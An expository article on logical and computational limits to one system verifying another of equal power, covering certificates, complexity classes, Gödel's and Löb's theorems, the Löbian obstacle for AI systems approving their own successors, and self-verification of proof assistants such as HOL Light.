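# Logical and computational limits on one system verifying another of equal power

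## What does it mean for one system to verify another of equal power?

In logic and computer science, verifying a claim means establishing that it is correct without taking anyone's word for it. A prover makes the claim and supplies evidence, and a verifier examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the claim. Either can be a person, a short program or a large AI system. Evidence that the verifier can check without trusting whoever produced it is called a certificate.

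Verification is harder when the verifier is no stronger than the prover, unlike in the usual picture of a teacher marking homework. Two bodies of theory are relevant to this harder case. In the 1930s, logicians including Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that no proof or algorithm can provide certain general guarantees. Once computers became common in the 1960s, researchers began asking which computations are practical to carry out, and the field of computational complexity grew out of that question. Both fields contain impossibility results, and it is easy to cite a result from one field where only results from the other apply.

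This question now matters in practice because AI models produce proofs and programs faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in complexity theory, together with a machine-checkable certificate. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

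### One answer and its certificate

A piece of arithmetic from 1903 shows how a certificate works. Numbers of the form $2^p-1$, with $p$ prime, have interested mathematicians for centuries. The French friar Marin Mersenne listed $2^{67}-1$ as a prime in 1644. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas devised a test for primality, and his calculations indicated that the number was composite after all, but the test does not produce factors. Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave them:

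$$2^{67}-1 = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

The search was laborious. Cole first used known restrictions on the divisors of such numbers to sift the numbers up to sixteen million, but found no factor, because the smaller one is twelve times larger than that. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, $x^2-y^2$, which factors as $(x+y)(x-y)$. Divisibility conditions left a few dozen families of candidates for $x$. Further sifting of one family, $x = 1{,}323{,}536{,}760k + 1{,}160{,}932{,}384$, left $k=287$, which gives $x = 381{,}015{,}982{,}504$ and both factors.

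According to a story that the mathematician Eric Temple Bell told decades later, Cole presented the result by silently multiplying it out on the blackboard, and said that finding it had taken him "three years of Sundays". Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, doubts the story because the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin* does not mention the ovation Bell described, and only Bell says how long the work took. Checking the result means multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit products and a long addition, and a patient schoolchild can do it.

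Lucas's calculations had also indicated that $2^{89}-1$ was composite, but it is prime. Because he gave no certificate, a reader who doubted his results had little choice but to redo the work. A reader can check Cole's factorization by multiplying the factors and can ignore how he found them, because an error in the search would not affect whether the product is correct.

### From one answer to every answer

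Suppose somebody turns Cole's method into a program and claims that it never gives a wrong answer. A single wrong output would refute the claim and serve as a certificate of the failure. The claim itself has no equally short certificate. Even a million successful tests would not rule out an error on an untested input. A proof of correctness would serve as a certificate, but there is no guarantee that someone can find one, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can settle such questions for all programs.

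The word "never" accounts for only part of the difficulty, because some claims about a great many cases have short proofs. Once someone has checked that both of Cole's factors are prime, which is also quick, the same line of arithmetic proves that no number from 2 to 193,707,720 divides $2^{67}-1$. That covers nearly two hundred million cases. A programmer can also sometimes build in a guarantee. For instance, a factoring program can multiply its factors together before printing them and print nothing if the product is wrong, so the guarantee depends only on the multiplication routine. This method works only when each answer can be checked quickly, and a program that recommends drug doses has no comparable check.

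A verifier might have the broader goal of showing that another system's reasoning is sound in general. For example, an AI system might act on any statement it can prove from its axioms. To vouch for that system in advance, a verifier would have to show that everything it will ever prove is true. Bug-free code would not be enough to guarantee this, because the axioms might be wrong.

### Proofs, theories and algorithms

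We need some terms from logic to make that last claim precise. A formal system, or theory, is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is one such theory. Set theory is a much stronger one, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of mathematics. In both theories, finding a proof can take a mathematician's whole career, even though checking it is routine.

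A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Logicians write Con($T$) for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses the consistency of a theory $T$. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "some number is at least as large as every number" is consistent, because the axiom holds for the numbers from 0 to 9 taken by themselves. It is unsound as a theory of all the whole numbers, which have no largest member. So a verifier that has ruled out contradictions in a system's reasoning has not yet ruled out false conclusions.

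"Sound" has a related meaning for verification protocols. A protocol is sound if the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small, stated probability, and complete if an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim.

The terms "undecidable" and "intractable" mark another divide between the fields. A class of questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Turing's example was whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. A single question of this kind is never undecidable, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct algorithm for it, even if nobody can tell which. A problem is intractable when an algorithm for it exists but the time or memory it needs grows too fast with the size of the input. More time and memory can make an intractable problem solvable for slightly larger inputs, but no amount of either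 makes an undecidable class decidable.

### Equal in what respect?

"Equal power" can mean that two systems reason from the same axioms, have the same limits on time and memory, or are equally good at finding answers. An impossibility result about one kind of equality may not apply to the others.

Faster hardware does not change which theorems follow from a set of axioms. Suppose a data centre only derives consequences of Peano arithmetic, while an old laptop checks proofs in set theory. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the laptop can check that proof. The data centre will never produce such a proof, however long it runs, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Logicians would say that set theory has greater proof-theoretic strength, a measure of how much a theory can prove.

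The ranking of the two machines reverses when the task is to factor a large number, because stronger axioms help little with long arithmetic, while more processors help a great deal. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to the coordination of computing capacity, not to a new algorithm.

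Two systems can accept the same axioms and have the same resources but differ in skill. Cole's colleagues accepted the same arithmetic and had the same tools as he did, but they had not found the factors. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a far larger gap in skill. An internal Claude model, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input, found an algorithm that refuted a standard conjecture about how hard a well-known logic problem is. The result has a formal version in Lean, a proof assistant whose checking program has no ability to find such proofs itself.

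Two copies of an AI model running on the same hardware have the same computing budget and the same skill. It is less clear whether they have "the same axioms", because a language model has no explicit list of axioms. The phrase properly applies only when the model must submit its conclusions as proofs in a stated theory.

### What a check costs

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length $n$ of the input. They consider the time manageable if it is polynomial, meaning that it stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a road map contains a route shorter than 50 kilometres between two towns.

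NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can be checked quickly even though solving it is painstaking. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A verifier given the 300 names has 44,850 pairs to look up. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

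In the class coNP, by contrast, the "no" answers have short certificates. "No 300 users of this network are all friends with one another" is a coNP claim. A single group of 300 mutual friends would refute it, but if the claim is true, no short proof is known that works in general. The claim that a program never errs takes the same form once its inputs have a fixed length, provided that each run is quick and a wrong answer is easy to recognise. Fixing the length also makes the question decidable, because every input could in principle be checked. But a program with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible combinations of them, far too many to check in practice.

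PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP, both of which include P. One PSPACE problem comes from a children's game in which players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, no name may be repeated, and a player who is stuck loses. The problem is to decide, for a given list of permitted names, whether the first player can force a win. A winning strategy would be evidence that they can, but it must include a reply to every move the opponent could make at each turn, so it soon becomes too long to write down. Interactive proofs, in which a verifier puts random questions to an untrusted prover, can nevertheless allow PSPACE claims to be checked quickly.

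It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most computer scientists, including Fortnow, believe that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% in the autumn, after AI systems refuted a related hardness conjecture, then raised it by a point when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

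The refuted conjecture also shows how to read statements about running time. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ switches on or off to meet a list of conditions that each mention at most three switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 whose running time grows roughly as $1.618^n$, which for a hundred switches means about $10^{21}$ steps instead of $10^{30}$. These figures bound the number of steps for the hardest input of a given size, and by themselves they don't show how long typical inputs take. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while practical solvers keep working well on the problems people care about.

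The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst case of 3-SAT requires exponential time. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved it false in October 2026, with algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. This result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A major theorem about running time can therefore have no practical effect, and the same can be true of an asymptotic barrier.

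No one has published a fast general method for factoring on ordinary computers, and much encryption depends on there being none, but no one has proved that none exists. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that older keys had become cheaper to break while 2048-bit keys remained secure. By early December there were unconfirmed rumours of a factoring breakthrough, and *NSA says AI labs have discovered vulnerabilities in encryption tools* (McLaughlin and Martin, 2026) reported the US National Security Agency's statement that AI laboratories had found a potential threat to encryption. Even if factoring turns out to be easy, a verifier can still check Cole's result by multiplication. Turing's theorem, by contrast, has been proved, so no cleverer algorithm could overturn it.

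### Where the obstacle might lie

When one AI system tries to vouch for another, the obstacle may be that the guarantee cannot be proved, that verifying it takes too much computation, or something else. The remedy depends on the obstacle. If the verifier's theory cannot prove the guarantee, faster chips won't help, and the choice is between stronger axioms and a more modest guarantee. If verification takes too much computation, a better algorithm or a prover that supplies certificates might help, but new axioms rarely will.

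Mathematics already offers one candidate for "something else." Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people translating a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the machine verifies a different theorem from the one they intended. Szeider compared the Lean statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result with the intended theorem and found that it expressed the theorem correctly, with a somewhat weaker bound. The same kind of error can occur when proving that a program never gives a wrong answer, because someone must first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. For a factoring program, the specification is that the factors are prime and multiply to the input. Nobody has a specification nearly as exact for an AI system that has to judge whether another is trustworthy.

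## What does incompleteness stop a system from proving about its equal?

Suppose that two AI systems each accept a conclusion only when they can prove it in Peano arithmetic. Each can check any proof the other produces, but neither can prove in advance that everything the other will prove is true, or even that the other will never prove a contradiction. This follows from theorems that Gödel published in 1931 and the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Both theorems have short proofs once it is clear how a theory about numbers can express statements about proofs.

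### Proofs as numbers

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is then a calculation, and Peano arithmetic can express that calculation and verify its result. For a theory $T$, let $\Box A$ be the sentence of arithmetic meaning "some number codes a $T$-proof of $A$", and let $\bot$ be the absurdity $0=1$. Con($T$) is the sentence $\neg\Box\bot$, which means that no number codes a $T$-proof of $0=1$.

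Löb's argument uses three facts about $\Box$, which logicians call the derivability conditions. With $T \vdash A$ short for "$T$ proves $A$", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for Peano arithmetic as follows:

- **D1.** If $T \vdash A$, then $T \vdash \Box A$.
- **D2.** $T \vdash \Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$.
- **D3.** $T \vdash \Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

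D1 holds because a proof is a finite object, so if a $T$-proof of $A$ exists, $T$ can verify it line by line. D2 holds because joining a proof of $A \to B$ to a proof of $A$ and adding one line gives a proof of $B$. D3 means that $T$ can prove D1 about itself, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the argument for Peano arithmetic at about a dozen pages.

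### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

The sentence $\Box A \to A$ means that if $A$ is provable, then $A$ is true. Someone who believes that $T$ is sound believes this for every $A$, so it is natural to expect $T$ to prove it for every $A$ too. Löb showed that $T$ proves it only where it is trivial, because $T$ already proves $A$:

$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box A \to A, \text{ then } T \vdash A.$$

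The proof starts from a lemma of Gödel's. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that $T$ proves to be equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has the property. Applied to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then $A$", the lemma supplies a sentence $L$ with $T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to A)$. The rest is bookkeeping:

1. $T \vdash L \to (\Box L \to A)$, which is half of the equivalence.
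2. $T \vdash \Box(L \to (\Box L \to A))$, from 1 by D1.
3. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to A)$, from 2 by D2.
4. $T \vdash \Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box A)$, from 3 by D2 again.
5. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box\Box L$, by D3.
6. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box A$, from 4 and 5.
7. $T \vdash \Box A \to A$, by assumption.
8. $T \vdash \Box L \to A$, from 6 and 7.
9. $T \vdash L$, from 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
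10. $T \vdash \Box L$, from 9 by D1.
11. $T \vdash A$, from 8 and 10.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares Löb's proof to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which begins with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The joke proof relies on a notion of truth that arithmetic cannot express. Löb's proof uses provability instead, which arithmetic can express, so its reasoning is valid.

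Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Con($T$) is the sentence $\neg\Box\bot$, which is equivalent to $\Box\bot \to \bot$. If $T$ proves this, then by Löb's theorem $T$ proves $\bot$ and is inconsistent. A consistent $T$ therefore does not prove Con($T$). *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) shows that $T$ itself proves that if $T$ is consistent, then $T$ does not prove Con($T$).

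The theorem requires that an algorithm can recognise the axioms of $T$ and that $T$ contains enough arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard proofs need roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than Peano arithmetic that covers step-by-step computation on whole numbers. Some theories that don't meet these conditions are complete, meaning that they prove or refute every sentence in their language. Examples are the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Euclidean geometry in its usual logical form.

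Con($T$) must also express consistency using the ordinary definition of provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant that counts a proof of $A$ only if no proof of "not $A$" has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, the same sentences are provable under both definitions. Yet $T$ can easily prove that $0=1$ is not provable in Rosser's sense. There is a proof of $0 \neq 1$ in $T$, and $T$ can prove that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of $0=1$. Any proof of $0=1$ with a larger code number does not count, by definition. The result therefore does not show that $T$ is consistent, because it would hold even if $T$ had such a proof.

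### Why two theories cannot vouch for each other

Adding a second system does not get around the theorem. If $S$ and $T$ are both consistent and $S$ proves that $T$ is consistent, then $T$ cannot prove that $S$ is. To show this, we need a generalisation of D3.

A $\Sigma_1$ (sigma-one) sentence states that some number passes a test that a program can carry out. For example, "$T$ is inconsistent" states that some number codes a $T$-proof of $0=1$. Even a modest theory of arithmetic can prove every true $\Sigma_1$ sentence, because a proof can give the number and the steps of the test. Logicians call this property $\Sigma_1$-completeness. *Provable* $\Sigma_1$-completeness means that $T$ can prove that $S$ has this property. In symbols, $T \vdash \sigma \to \Box_S\,\sigma$ for every $\Sigma_1$ sentence $\sigma$, where $\Box_S$ stands for provability in $S$.

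Suppose that both theories meet the conditions of Gödel's theorem, and that each proves the other consistent.

1. $S \vdash \text{Con}(T)$, by assumption.
2. $T \vdash \Box_S\,\text{Con}(T)$. The proof in step 1 is a finite object, so $T$ can verify it. This uses ordinary $\Sigma_1$-completeness.
3. $T \vdash \neg\text{Con}(T) \to \Box_S\,\neg\text{Con}(T)$. This uses provable $\Sigma_1$-completeness, which applies because $\neg\text{Con}(T)$ is a $\Sigma_1$ sentence.
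4. $T \vdash \neg\text{Con}(T) \to \neg\text{Con}(S)$. By steps 2 and 3, if $T$ were inconsistent, $S$ would prove both Con($T$) and its negation.
5. $T \vdash \text{Con}(S) \to \text{Con}(T)$, which is step 4 turned round.
6. $T \vdash \text{Con}(S)$, by assumption.
7. $T \vdash \text{Con}(T)$, from 5 and 6.

Two consistent theories $S$ and $T$ of sufficient strength cannot each prove the other's consistency. If they did, $T$ would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, and the same argument with the names exchanged shows that $S$ would be too.

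Adding more systems does not avoid this limit. If $T$ proves Con($S$) and $S$ proves Con($R$), then the reasoning in steps 2 to 5 shows that $T$ proves Con($R$). In a ring of a hundred theories, each proving the next one consistent, every theory would prove its own consistency. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to show that two measures of a theory's strength never rank two of the theories it studies in opposite orders.

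The mutual result leaves open whether one of two theories can prove the other consistent. If the theories are consistent and equally strong, neither can. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, ranks $S$ no higher than $T$ when a fixed base theory proves that if $T$ is consistent, so is $S$. Two theories are equal when this holds in both directions. If $T$ contains the base theory and proves Con($S$) for an equal $S$, then $T$ also proves Con($T$), so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem $T$ is inconsistent.

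Two systems can be equal in this sense without having the same axioms. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) gives the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and ZFC with the continuum hypothesis added. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The second theory proves everything the first does and more, but the two have the same consistency strength, so the second still cannot prove ZFC consistent.

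### How a stronger theory vouches for a weaker one

ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In ZFC, one can construct the set of whole numbers and define what it means for a sentence of arithmetic to be true of that set. One can then prove that all the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is therefore true, so it is sound. It is also consistent, because $0=1$ is false and so Peano arithmetic does not prove it. One cannot carry out this argument in Peano arithmetic, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic.

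Proving ZFC consistent also requires a stronger theory. Set theorists study axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets, called large cardinals, exist. In Hamkins's example, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal implies that there is a set in which all the axioms of ZFC hold, along with an axiom supplying endlessly many smaller large cardinals. Anyone who accepts that a Mahlo cardinal exists can therefore prove ZFC consistent. By Gödel's theorem, though, ZFC with the Mahlo axiom added cannot prove its own consistency.

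This ranking does not depend on intelligence or speed. A slow, unimaginative parent that works in ZFC can prove that every theorem a brilliant successor derives from Peano arithmetic is true. If both work in ZFC, the parent cannot do this without an additional axiom, which a dull system can accept as readily as a brilliant one.

"Stronger" needs some care, because a theory can prove another consistent without including it. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow (2018) points out that a proof of Con(Peano arithmetic) may come from a system that is neither weaker nor stronger than Peano arithmetic in terms of the theorems it proves. One can start with primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker, and add a single principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove but that a mathematician can examine on its own merits. The resulting system has greater consistency strength than Peano arithmetic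 but lacks many of its theorems.

Some theories cannot be ranked against each other by strength. Hamkins describes a sentence $\eta$ such that adding $\eta$ to Peano arithmetic, and adding its negation instead, gives two theories of which neither ranks above the other. Logicians construct such examples for this purpose, and many set theorists regard them as artificial. The theories that mathematicians use do seem to fall into a single order, although Hamkins disputes that this is a law and offers more natural counterexamples. If two systems work in familiar theories, usually either the theories are equally strong or one is stronger. When one is stronger, only the system using it can prove the other's theory consistent.

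### A parent and its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what these theorems would mean for an AI system that builds its own successors. They modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest version of the model runs into a difficulty now known as the Löbian obstacle.

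In this version, a parent takes an action only if it can prove in a theory $T$ that the action serves its goal. The environment is idealised, so that such a proof really is a guarantee. The parent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Let Safe($b$) mean that action $b$ serves the goal. By reading the successor's program, the parent can prove that, for every action $b$:

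$$\text{if the successor does } b, \text{ then } \Box\,\text{Safe}(b).$$

To approve the successor, the parent needs to prove something slightly different:

$$\text{if the successor does } b, \text{ then } \text{Safe}(b).$$

The missing step is $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b)$ for every $b$. Suppose the successor is to run a warehouse, and let $b$ be driving a forklift through the wall. If $T$ proved this implication for $b$, then by Löb's theorem $T$ would also prove that $b$ is safe. The same would be true of every other action. If $T$ also proves that the forklift action is unsafe, as it should, then $T$ would be inconsistent.

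So the parent can infer that an action is safe from the existence of a proof in $T$ only if $T$ already proves that action safe. If the parent knew beforehand which actions the successor would choose, it could try to prove each of them safe, but then it would hardly need a successor to find them. The parent acts on its own proofs in $T$ and would act on the successor's proofs if it could see them, but it cannot rely on the mere fact that a proof in $T$ will exist.

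A parent can approve a successor if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ together with the axiom $\Box_{T_n} A \to A$ for every sentence $A$. A parent using $T_5$ can approve a successor using $T_4$, because its axioms let it infer $A$ from the fact that $T_4$ proves $A$. That successor can approve one using $T_3$, and so on down to $T_0$, after which further generations have to give up parts of arithmetic. Later generations can therefore trust fewer theories and prove fewer theorems. For instance, ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain fast-growing sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach zero, but Peano arithmetic does not.

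Starting from a stronger theory can make the chain longer, but the chain still ends. Walsh (2021), *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, proves a precise version of this for theories that can express statements about sets of whole numbers and whose axioms a program can list. There is no infinite sequence of such theories in which every theory is sound for a certain broad class of these statements and proves that the next theory is sound for that class. A line of agents that approve their successors in this way can last for any finite number of generations, but not forever.

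### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

Even without Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof of Con($T$) in $T$ would give little reason to trust $T$, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including the one that expresses its own consistency. With the theorem, such a proof shows that $T$ is inconsistent, provided $T$ meets the theorem's conditions.

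A consistent theory can also prove its own inconsistency. Oxford University Press's blog (2016) describes how to build one by adding to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new theory is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel ruled out. Yet it contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that it shares the supposed contradiction. Because the added axiom is false, the theory would wrongly reject Peano arithmetic if used as a verifier.

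A proof that another system is consistent is more dependable than a proof that it is inconsistent. Suppose that $S$ is consistent and proves Con($T$). If $T$ were inconsistent, $S$ could verify the contradiction and would also prove $\neg$Con($T$), which would make $S$ inconsistent. So $T$ is consistent. This conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that $S$ is consistent, so someone who seriously doubts Peano arithmetic will get little reassurance from a consistency proof in a stronger theory such as ZFC, which assumes a great deal more.

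In the 1920s Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of powerful theories within a much weaker one that nobody doubted. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that the second incompleteness theorem rules this out, since the powerful theory can prove everything the weak one can and so would prove its own consistency. A small, well-understood theory therefore cannot certify the consistency of a larger theory that contains it. For someone checking a new and untested AI reasoner, this limit matters more than the reasoner's inability to prove its own consistency.

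The Löbian obstacle remains even though self-proofs are weak evidence. The parent already relies on $T$ when it acts, and it needs the soundness of $T$ as a working premise to delegate, not to persuade a sceptic. The rule "act only on what you can prove" prevents the parent from using that premise, even if the premise is true and everyone outside the system accepts it.

### What the theorems leave open

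Incompleteness does not stop a verifier from checking a peer's proof and accepting the conclusion, whatever else the peer's theory might prove. A successor could therefore avoid this limit by sending each proof to its parent before acting. This gives up some of the benefit of delegation, because the parent must stay available and check the proofs.

The theorems also allow many general guarantees about programs. In the warehouse example, the parent could prove that the successor never acts without a proof, and it might prove that the forklift's speed never exceeds a limit. If the successor chose only from ten actions that $T$ proves safe, the parent could approve it outright. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that covers every statement the successor's theory might prove.

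Peano arithmetic comes close to proving its own consistency because it proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) calls such a theory reflexive, and *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) describes this property as a good approximation to a consistency proof. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so it would have to arise in a part that Peano arithmetic can prove consistent. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove the single sentence "every finite part is consistent". It can likewise be easier to vouch for proofs below a fixed length than for all proofs at once.

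The theorems also do not prevent anyone from having good reasons to trust a theory. They concern what $T$ proves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians can still establish the consistency of many theories by a conclusive argument. Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent because its axioms are plainly true of the whole numbers. Trusting a system's theory is also different from trusting the system, since a system with bad goals can reason soundly and base a harmful plan on true theorems.

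*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay from an online AI safety forum, tries to use this kind of trust to remove the problem. It argues that every reasoner, human or artificial, already relies on an unproved belief that its logic fits the world. An agent can extend this belief to any proof in the same logic, whoever produced it, and can revise the belief if experience contradicts it. A commenter replied that adding the belief to the logic $L$ produces a new system that trusts $L$ but not itself. The essay's author answered that the parent needs to trust only the successor's proofs in $L$, not the larger system.

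That answer works when the agent delegates once to a successor that confines itself to $L$. It is less convincing when the successor must also approve successors, because it then needs the same extra belief as the original agent. The commenter also asked how the belief would affect what the agent does, and the essay gives no definite rule. If the agent still acts only on proofs, the belief doesn't affect its actions. If it may act on the belief, its designers have changed the rule that created the obstacle, and they need another account of when such a belief is justified.

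*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value instead of demanding proof. It credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities. Logicians have also found unusual theories that prove their own consistency but are too weak to meet the conditions of Gödel's theorem.

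## Can the incompleteness barrier be avoided, and at what price?

The simplest way around Gödel's second theorem is for a verifier that works in a theory $T$ to adopt Con($T$), which it cannot prove, as a new axiom. The verifier can then trust $T$'s proofs that something never happens, such as "the forklift's control program never outputs a speed above the limit". If such a claim were false, there would be a counterexample, and $T$ could prove that it was one. So if $T$ is consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true. The verifier can therefore accept every "never" claim that its successor proves in $T$, without reading the proofs.

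Trusting a proof that something eventually happens requires more than the consistency of the theory, because a consistent theory can prove that a search will succeed when it never does. For example, Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will succeed. To accept "the program eventually finds a route" because $T$ proves it, the parent needs a reflection principle, $\Box A \to A$, for sentences of this kind.

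With either addition, the verifier has a new theory that still cannot prove its own consistency. It can keep adding an axiom for each new theory, and in 1939 Turing asked how far this could go. The sequence starts with Peano arithmetic as $T_0$, and each added axiom gives the next theory, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on. Combining all of these gives $T_\omega$, and the sequence continues with $T_{\omega+1}$, using the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962 with a stronger reflection principle. As Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) note in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, such sequences prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but only in a rather technical sense.

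Turing's argument shows why that qualification matters. He added only consistency axioms and showed that any true "never" claim is provable by stage $\omega+1$. Suppose the claim is that every number passes a certain test. A program lists the axioms of $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, testing one more number before each entry. Let $U$ be the theory whose axioms are everything on the list. If a number ever fails, the program adds Con($U$) to the list.

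Because the claim is true, no number fails the test, so $U$ is just $T_\omega$, and $U$ + Con($U$) is a legitimate stage $\omega+1$. This theory proves the claim by contradiction. If some number failed the test, $U$ would contain the axiom Con($U$) and so would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, which contradicts the axiom Con($U$) of $U$ + Con($U$).

The proof is valid but useless to a verifier, because the verifier would have to know that the claim is true before it could know that the theory is trustworthy. If the claim were false, the same program would have produced an inconsistent theory, which proves every statement.

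### What proof assistants had to assume

In working software it is possible to say exactly which extra assumption somebody made. HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, or HOL, which can express statements about numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on. Its kernel is about 400 lines of code in the programming language OCaml. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel. HOL cannot prove Con(HOL), so Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, proved two results close to it:

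- HOL with one additional axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Harrison proved consistency by building a model, which assigns a set to each of HOL's types. HOL begins with an infinite type, and from any type it can form a larger one, the type of all properties of the first. The model therefore needs a single collection big enough to hold all of these sets. HOL cannot prove that such a collection exists, so the additional axiom asserts that it does. Few mathematicians would object, because ordinary set theory proves that such a collection exists. If the system being verified lacks the axiom of infinity, every type in the model is finite, and they all fit inside a single infinite set, which HOL already has.

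Few people want a version of HOL without the axiom of infinity, but Harrison had a practical reason for the second proof. Almost all the implementation bugs in versions of HOL had involved renaming variables, and those bugs lead to a contradiction whether or not one assumes infinity. A proof about the weaker logic therefore addresses most of the bugs found in practice.

The proof risks circularity, since a bug in HOL Light might have let through a false proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would first appear in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a similar logic but quite different code.

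Harrison left out the rules for introducing new definitions and used a simplified model of OCaml. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later covered these rules and verified an implementation of the kernel in another language, CakeML (*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*).

Milawa, a prover written in Lisp, lets a user replace its entire proof checker without adding an axiom, given a proof that the old checker can prove everything the new one accepts. Gödel's theorem does not forbid such a proof, because the proof does not rule out that both checkers are unsound. The new checker can take larger steps and work faster, but it proves no new theorems and is only as trustworthy as the old one.

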